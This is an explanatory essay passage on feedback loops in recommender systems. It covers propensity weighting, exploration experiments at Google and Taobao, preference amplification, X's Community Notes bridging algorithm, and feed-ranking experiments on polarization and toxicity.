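| 50 | 50 | 50 | 71 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 82 |

The overall error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation. A limit of 50 gives the smallest error of the three here, but with a million visitors the unclipped total would be accurate to about 3%, while the clipped total would still be half the correct value. Clipping also underrates posts that few people see, as the original bias did.

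Google's engineers could not get propensity weighting to work on the YouTube Music homepage. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that training was unstable in the versions they tried, including those with clipped weights, so they never tested the method on users. They based the weights on an earlier model's predicted click rates, so this is weak evidence about weights based on the measured chance that a user saw an item.

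### Showing items the model would have hidden

Weighting cannot correct for an item that had no chance of appearing, because the log has no records of it to weight. The operator has to show such items to some users. Showing items at random gives a ranking system data that its own predictions did not select, much as keeping human-written text in the training data does for a language model.

Ratings of randomly selected items also avoid the bias that arises when people choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Marlin and colleagues that asked people to rate random items and compared the results with ratings of items people had picked themselves. People tended to pick items they liked, and were more likely to rate something if they found it very good or very bad.

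If a site has few items to test, it can learn which ones get more clicks by showing them at random in a small share of its slots. Suppose a site fills a million slots a day and gives 1% of them to randomly chosen untested posts. With 100 untested posts, each is shown about 100 times. A post with a 10% click rate then gets about ten clicks and one with a 2% rate gets about two, so the site can usually tell them apart. If the random posts average a 2% click rate and the usual ones 10%, the site loses only 0.8% of its clicks. But with 10,000 untested posts, each is shown about once, and the site learns almost nothing about any of them.

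Large platforms therefore direct exploration towards items whose appeal is uncertain. Thompson sampling, which Jiang and colleagues simulated, does this by randomly drawing one of each item's plausible click rates and favouring the items with the highest draws. Suppose one post has a 6% click rate after 10,000 showings and another has 5% after 100. Because the second estimate is much less certain, its draw is higher about 32% of the time. This exploration fades as evidence accumulates. If both posts had 10,000 showings and the same click rates, the second post's draw would be higher about once in 1,000 times.

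In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to a Google short-video platform with billions of users. A neural network already summarised each user-video pair as 128 numbers. The team used these numbers to estimate how unfamiliar a pair was compared with those in the log, and made the random draws vary more for unfamiliar pairs. So a new video on a well-known subject could count as less uncertain than a new video unlike any other.

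### What exploration did at Google

An ordinary experiment can make exploration look worse than it is. Users in the test group put up with unfamiliar videos, but what the system learns from their responses also improves recommendations for the control group. Su and colleagues therefore divided both users and videos into groups, and showed each group of users only its own set of videos. They gave each group equal shares of users and videos, such as 5% of each, because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get only a twentieth of the exploratory exposure it would get after a full launch.

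In one such test, the system reserved slots for new and rarely watched videos. A video lost access to them after a set number of positive reactions, and the team counted only the reactions it received afterwards. Over three months, 48% more videos than in the control group passed 10,000 of these later reactions, and 54% more passed 10 million. These videos succeeded without continued help, but they left the reserved slots with a record of reactions that other videos lacked. The result shows how much early exposure matters, but does not prove that the videos were better than the ones they displaced.

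The uncertainty-based method had a much smaller effect. The number of videos with more than 100 later reactions within a week rose by 5.3%, compared with 119% for the reserved slots. In a separate six-week test on users, positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and people reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, although Google estimated satisfaction using a model that predicts survey answers.

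In the test most relevant to the feedback loop, Su and colleagues trained one model only on the log of a group shown exploratory recommendations and another only on the log of a group that wasn't. They then ran both models in the same system with exploration switched off. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory log, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Since neither group of users in this comparison saw exploratory recommendations, the exploratory log is the likely cause.

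*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), another study on a platform with billions of users, suggests that exploration can also change what people post. It reports that when the platform reserved a slot for new items for a month, creators uploaded more and short-term engagement fell slightly.

Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, found that boosting unfamiliar items on the feed of the Chinese shopping site Taobao produced no significant gain in discovery, because the ranking model overestimated the appeal of items it had little data on. They instead reused items that had scored highly in earlier rankings but had never been shown. Users discovered 3.5% more product categories and watched 2.6% more videos to the end. The method needs no extra training, but it relies on the model's existing scores, so it cannot help an item that the model wrongly scores low.

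### Correcting many rounds at once

After several rounds of retraining, a system's log combines choices by a series of models, each trained on reactions to the ones before. Standard propensity weighting assumes that a single system produced the whole log. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes weighting each reaction according to the chance that the model in use at the time would show that item to that user. The operator knows this chance if its system chooses items at random with set probabilities.

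The basic method requires every possible recommendation to have some chance in every round. Many systems break this rule, for example by never recommending the same film twice, and a chance of zero would call for an infinite weight. Krauth and colleagues fill such gaps with reactions from other rounds. For a system that shows one new pair of user and item per round, they give the weight as:

weight = N / (N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t) / (N − s + 1) × 1/p]

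Here N is the number of possible pairs, s is the round in which the pair appeared, t is the current round, and p is the pair's chance of appearing in round s. With ten possible pairs, the weight of a pair that appeared in the first round changes as follows:

| Chance of appearing in round 1 | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 5 | Weight after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.6 | 10 |
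| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 50 | 32.2 | 10 |

At first, the unlikely pair counts 25 times as much as the likely one. The difference shrinks as the log fills up and disappears when the log contains every pair, because there is then no selection to correct.

Filling the gaps requires further assumptions. Recommending one item must not change how people rate another in the same round, people's responses must stay the same over time, and every item must have had some chance of being recommended to each person in at least one round. A feed that always shows its highest-scoring posts breaks the last condition for most pairs of people and posts. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a model that includes time could handle changing tastes, but the operator would have to know how tastes change.

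They tested the method only in simulations. On a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it cut the squared prediction error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. In two other simulated settings, it predicted ratings better than an uncorrected system, but usually worse than one trained on randomly chosen items.

The correction made different users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on film ratings, but more alike in one adapted from Chaney and colleagues' work. In the second simulation, training on random items also made them more alike. An unbiased log can therefore lead to more uniform recommendations, for example if it shows more accurately which items nearly everyone likes.

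### When tastes follow the recommendations

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people's responses change. Their system represents each user's tastes and each item's features as lists of numbers and combines the two into a score. A positive score means the user is more likely than not to enjoy the item.

In the model, people drift towards the system's predictions about them. If the system predicts a chance above 50% that someone will like an item, the real chance is somewhat higher than predicted, and if it predicts a chance below 50%, the real chance is somewhat lower than predicted. In a version with one feature and a moderately impressionable user, the system might predict 62% when the real chance is 79%. After an update, it predicts 66%, but by then the real chance is 83%.

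Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the estimated preferences grow stronger in every round if the items differ along every dimension the system uses and the system starts with some estimate of the user's tastes, however slight. In Perdomo and colleagues' examples, predictions and behaviour could agree at a stable point. In this model, they agree only if the system predicts exactly a 50% chance that the user will like each item, and any small deviation grows. The proof depends on the assumed drift, which doesn't account for people who get bored.

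In simulations, removing most of the objectionable items did not stop the system from showing more and more of them to users inclined to like them, even when the items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Updating the estimates of users' tastes more slowly kept recommendations more varied.

Facebook could not easily change how quickly its production system learned, so the live experiment lowered the scores of certain videos instead. The researchers picked users for whom more than 25% of recommended videos in a week were likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users for three weeks, and left another 37,000 as a control group. The first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

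The experiment is good evidence that a platform can sometimes reduce repetitive content without losing engagement. It is weak evidence for the theory, because a lower score reduces a video's exposure whether or not tastes have drifted, and the experiment did not measure what people wanted before or after. Someone also had to decide which videos to demote, and no one can make that judgement by correcting the log.

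### Which corrections last

A correction can work at first and fail later. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that the loop keeps running and can bring the disparity back. Most researchers do not test for this. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies of popularity bias used fixed data and never updated the model.

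Their own search found 347 papers, of which 24 tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or in live use. That small share overstates how neglected such tests are, because many of the other papers were not about feedback loops. Still, the 24 provide limited evidence for choosing a remedy. Fourteen used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Of the ten with live tests, seven measured only performance, such as clicks, and a rise in clicks does not show that a bias has shrunk.

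Stoecker and colleagues classify the remedies but do not rank them by how long they worked. They cite simulations by Akpinar and colleagues in which initially successful corrections failed in the long run.

The YouTube Music tests allow a more direct comparison, because Ranganathan and colleagues tried several remedies on the same homepage. Each ran for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. The table gives the statistically significant changes in engagement and in the variety of artists:

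| Change to the system | Releases up to a week old | Music new to the user | Variety of artists | Homepage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of recent releases | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Spread the list across release dates | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| Give recent days more weight in training | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
| Correct for position | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
| Estimate uncertainty without using it | +1.87% | – | – | – |
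| Raise the scores of uncertain items | +3.30% | – | −0.95% | – |
| Give uncertain examples more weight in training | – | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |

Raising the scores of recent releases had the clearest short-lived effect. Users saw many more new releases at first, but the number returned to normal within a few days. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the drop to the learning loop, since the model retrained on showings that had attracted few clicks. But the homepage also has separate rules that demote overexposed items, and these react faster than the model, so retraining may not be the main reason.

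To correct for position, the engineers added a small network whose only inputs are an item's place on the page and the type of device. During training, its output accounts for the clicks that come from a good position, and the live system leaves it out. The correction shifted exposure from the most popular items to obscure ones, but it hurt new releases, because those by famous artists had benefited from the old bias. It can also remove too much, because the previous model put the items it predicted people would like at the top, so position partly reflects real appeal.

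Exploration helped new releases most. But adding the uncertainty estimate to the model without using it for ranking produced more than half of the gain, and Ranganathan and colleagues cannot fully explain why. Showing people uncertain items may therefore have contributed less than the headline figure suggests.

Two weeks is also too short to show whether people's musical tastes broadened. The best evidence for a lasting benefit remains Su and colleagues' three-month comparison of models trained on different logs.

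### Problems outside the log

Better data cannot bring back the kinds of posts that people have stopped making, such as the full recipes that home cooks abandoned for short clips. Exploration can help by giving new work an audience, as the rise in uploads suggests, but creators will return to longer videos only if they expect the audience to last.

Weighting also cannot recover the tastes people would have had under another system. In the earlier example of a user whose click rate on celebrity videos rose from 20% to 60%, an accurate correction gives 60% because that is now the user's actual click rate. To estimate the earlier figure, the platform would need old records or data from comparable users who had not received the recommendations.

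The most serious limit of correcting the data is that it leaves a harmful objective in place and helps the system pursue it. If a ranking formula rewards posts for replies, a model trained on a corrected log will predict angry replies more accurately, and the formula will still reward the posts that get them.

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how this can happen. In 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users whose feeds favoured these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. with 100,000 whose feeds did not. The boost stopped after a user received one of the videos, and only 18.5% of the first group received any, compared with 2.3% of the second.

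Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues describe the reminders as forced exploration. The system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. The reminders exposed this error, and later feeds contained more celebrity content. Some users may also have started looking for the celebrities on their own, which would explain part of the lasting increase without any change in the recommender.

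## Changing what ranking rewards and who controls it

A platform can also change its ranking formula to reward something other than engagement, or let users and outside developers choose the formula.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Jonathan Stray and colleagues compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They chose three through a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension gave each participant one of the five on all three platforms, except for a control group, which kept the platforms' own order. The main sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

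| Ranking | What it changed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 s.d. |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat | No significant change |
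| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 s.d. |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but the sample was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another. Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side.

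The effects on time spent differed by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The team has no explanation for the difference, but suggests that X's own ranking was not holding people's attention as well as it could.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, such as seeing something that affected them negatively. An index of these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that users did not follow. The experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news.

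Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and three changed significantly. Polarization and reported experiences fell, and time spent on X rose. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would pass a 5% test about 40% of the time, but three or more would pass only about 1% of the time. The rankings very probably changed something. The fall in polarization is the least certain of the three because it met only the 5% threshold, while the other two met a 1% threshold.

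### Whether so small an effect matters

The change in any one person is too small to notice. If polarization scores follow a bell curve and everyone shifts by 0.027 standard deviations, a random person with a new ranking is less polarized than a random person without one 50.8% of the time.

If the same shift occurred across a country, the share of people whose hostility is more than two standard deviations above the original average would fall from 2.28% to 2.13%. That is about 140,000 fewer people in a population of 100 million. This estimate assumes that the most hostile people respond like everyone else. The reduction also matters only if less hostility changes what people do, and the experiment found no significant change in support for political violence.

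*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post about its results, compares the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas some of the 1.5 degrees came from cooler feelings towards people's own party. The challenge's rankings therefore improved feelings about opponents by less than the comparison suggests.

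The team expects the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. This argument is fairly safe, because participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if other posts spread further. These two arguments are less certain, because they depend on parts of the feedback loop that the experiment did not change.

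### What an extension leaves unchanged

Like the earlier feed experiments, this one involved too few people to change the shared training log or give creators a reason to write differently. It therefore cannot show what would happen after several rounds of retraining or how creators would respond.

Creators' responses could make a new ranking work better or worse. A senator who found that calm explanations reached more voters might write more of them. But people could also learn to raise their posts' scores without improving the posts. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly measured comment length. On a platform that ranked comments by that score, people could have gained readers just by writing longer comments.

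X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, is a rare case where the reward changed for everyone at once. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X originally published a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. In February 2022 it switched to bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

### How bridging works

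As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, the system predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

It estimates all these numbers from past ratings. Two people who usually rate the same notes differently get positions of opposite sign. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the disagreement, and the note gets little credit for helpfulness.

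Suppose 200 people rate each of two notes, 180 from one side and 20 from the other:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, larger side | 95% | 70% |
| Helpful, smaller side | 10% | 70% |
| Helpful, everyone | 86.5% | 70% |
| Average of the two sides | 52.5% | 70% |

Under the old rule, X would publish A but not B. In a simplified version of bridging, the two sides count equally. If the overall average and raters' generosity account for 0.20 of each rating, A's helpfulness is 0.325 and B's is 0.50. The threshold is 0.40, so X would now publish only B.

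The real system also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that its scoring has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary ratings of zero:

score = helpfulness × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

A note like B, with a helpfulness of 0.50, needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note at 0.45 needs 72. Requiring more ratings prevents a few early raters from deciding the result, but it makes publication depend on how much attention a note gets as well as its quality.

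### Slow notes, false agreement and majorities

X publishes only about 9% of proposed Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte cites research in which a published note cut reposts by 45% to 62%, and other research suggesting that about 80% of a post's engagement happens before a note appears. In a reconstruction of X's main scoring model, Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every requirement except the helpfulness threshold. About a third of them had good enough ratings but not enough of them.

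Faster publication can make manipulation easier. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this added 35,945 notes. But it also let five coordinated accounts get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under X's system.

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, because coordinated accounts must seem to disagree with each other before their agreement counts. Selvam and colleagues show that coordinated raters can still fake this kind of consensus. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes, and they report that X has since added countermeasures. Even without coordination, a small group of very active raters strongly influences which notes appear, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*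 (2026).

A true note can also go unpublished because people disagree about politics. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement to appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (October 2026) reported that the ratings company NewsGuard found no published note on 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections. That figure alone does not show whether volunteers disagreed about the notes, rated them too slowly or never wrote them.

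The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that agreement between two large groups can come at the expense of a third in countries whose divisions do not fit on a single scale. Suppose two large parties disagree about taxes but share a prejudice against an ethnic minority. If the system learns only the split over taxes, a misleading note about the minority could win approval from both parties and appear to reflect a consensus. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had only limited data on how Meta's version works, so its warning concerns the design rather than observed results.

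A whole feed chosen this way might also be dull, because it could favor uncontroversial posts about things like recipes and pets. Diverse Approval limited this problem by replacing political posts only with other political posts. Even so, it was the only one of the five rankings to reduce time on X, though its effects on Facebook and Reddit were not significant. The result is weak evidence about a feed based on real people's approval, because the language model predicted what Republicans and Democrats would value and the team did not systematically check those predictions.

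### How raters responded to the new rule

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after X switched to bridging. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, and the change remained when the researchers looked only at people active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, and the new rule left more notes without a verdict.

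The extra negativity may have arisen because new contributors had to earn points before they could write notes, and they earned points by giving ratings that matched the eventual consensus. Spotting one flaw in a note takes less work than checking that its sources support it, so a negative rating was an easier way to earn points. If this explanation is right, contributors adapted to the new reward in a way its designers had not intended.

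Ten independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. X's user base and the news also changed over these months, so the study cannot prove that bridging caused the shift among contributors. It does cover how participants behave when a new rule applies to everybody, which the extension experiments could not.

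### Hiding toxic posts

Another way to try to improve a feed, instead of rewarding agreement, is to remove hostile posts. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a 2026 University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, reports a six-week test of this on Facebook, X and Reddit. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of people would call toxic. This cut the toxic share of what the group saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

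Among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group relative to the control group. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and depression by about one point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points. Part of the control group had a similar number of posts hidden at random, with no detectable effect on symptoms, so a shorter feed does not explain the result.

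Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hostile posts often come from people users know or from their own political side, so hiding them also hides what those people care about. For example, a filter that hides a friend's furious post about a school closure also hides that the friend cares about the closure. In support of this, the harm was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit. Filtered users also compared themselves less favourably with others, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour.

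The finding needs an independent replication. The main analysis includes only about half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout did not differ by group. The loneliness result comes from fewer people because the researchers added those questions partway through. Three of the four authors also worked on Stray and colleagues' experiment, in which moving toxic posts down the feed had no significant effect on wellbeing. That experiment left the posts available to anyone who scrolled, and the two experiments used different questions, so both results could be right. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

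The filter had no detectable effect on what the platforms sent. Before filtering, toxic posts made up 8.6% of the feed in the treatment group and 7.8% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. If people received more toxic posts mainly because they reacted to them, six weeks of filtering might have reduced the number sent. However, participants could still see and answer toxic posts on their phones, so the platforms still had reactions to learn from.

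### Buttons and settings

Users can also try to correct a feed themselves. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), automated accounts watched videos on a topic until YouTube recommended more of them, then tried several ways of removing the topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. But 44% of people surveyed did not know the button existed. People are also less consistent than a program and may ignore many unwanted videos before rejecting one.

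These buttons correct mistakes after they happen. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports interviews with 15 people. One participant had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then kept seeing them. Another liked horror videos during the day but not at night, so rejecting horror altogether would not give them what they wanted.

A simpler option for users is a chronological feed. About a quarter of the American X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used one, and Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer an option without profiling. Switching changes what people see, but the new feed still includes accounts they followed because of earlier recommendations.

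More detailed controls let users filter topics or describe in words what they want, but they take effort to set up and to update as interests change, and most people open a feed to be entertained. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) went beyond topics in *Alexandria*, with a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed by values the user picks from a list of 78. After studies with 12 and 257 people, they concluded that a short list would not cover what different users want.

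### Feeds built by other people

Someone who doesn't want to design a feed can use one made by somebody else. Middleware is software from independent providers that takes over a platform's ranking or moderation. A newspaper might offer a feed with fact-checks, and a parents' group might offer one suitable for children. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has allowed third-party feeds since 2023. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's operator, whose server returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a custom feed that recommends academic papers.

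*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Bluesky has more than 45 million users and 100,000 custom feeds. These figures don't measure how many people read the feeds. An earlier study, *Bluesky* (2024), found that 139,033 users had publicly liked at least one feed. Likes are only a rough guide to use, because people can read a feed without liking it, or like one and forget about it.

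Most custom feeds select posts by keyword. A gardening feed might show every post that contains "tomatoes". Such a feed does not learn from clicks, so it avoids the loops that run through a user's history and the shared log. People can still tailor their posts to it. One of the 24 feed creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had to deal with spam and self-promotion in a nature feed that selected posts by hashtag and emoji.

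Feed creators who want to offer feeds closer to a commercial recommender lack the data. Bluesky keeps detailed records of how people interact with posts, but creators receive little feedback. They are unpaid hobbyists, and some pay for servers. Sharing more data would help them build better feeds, but it would also spread information about users' habits among thousands of strangers. Several members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project intended to let Bluesky users choose or create feeds with rankings like those in the team's experiment.

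### Whether a ranking can be neutral

Supporters of chronological feeds can call them neutral because the ordering ignores a post's content. Critics can object that it still favours frequent posters. Supporters use "neutral" to mean equal treatment of every opinion, while critics use it to mean equal exposure for every group. A ranking can treat opinions equally without giving groups equal exposure, and what counts as equal exposure depends on the choice of baseline.

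Rankings designed to reduce hostility involve more explicit value judgements. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. But demoting posts that a classifier labels as moral outrage could push down a post exposing police brutality along with one insulting immigrants. Challenging Stereotypes also excluded posts that its model rated as strongly partisan in either direction. Someone who thinks one side is right and the other dangerous has reason to object to a system that treats moderate posts as the safest.

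Letting users choose avoids imposing one set of values on everyone, but it may not reduce division. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what readers said they wanted, readers saw fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by broader values could have a similar effect even without using party labels, because Democrats and Republicans tend to prioritize some values differently. A person who asked for more posts about tradition might mostly get conservative ones. Users would then have chosen their own echo chamber, which some people would consider a legitimate use of their freedom and others a failure of the system.

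Bridging has the opposite problem, because it can show people opponents' posts that they would not have asked for. Of the five rankings, Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, but it also made people's reported experiences worse, which might lead many users to switch it off. A platform could make such a ranking the default and let people opt out, but the platform would still have most of the influence if most people kept the default, as they did on X.
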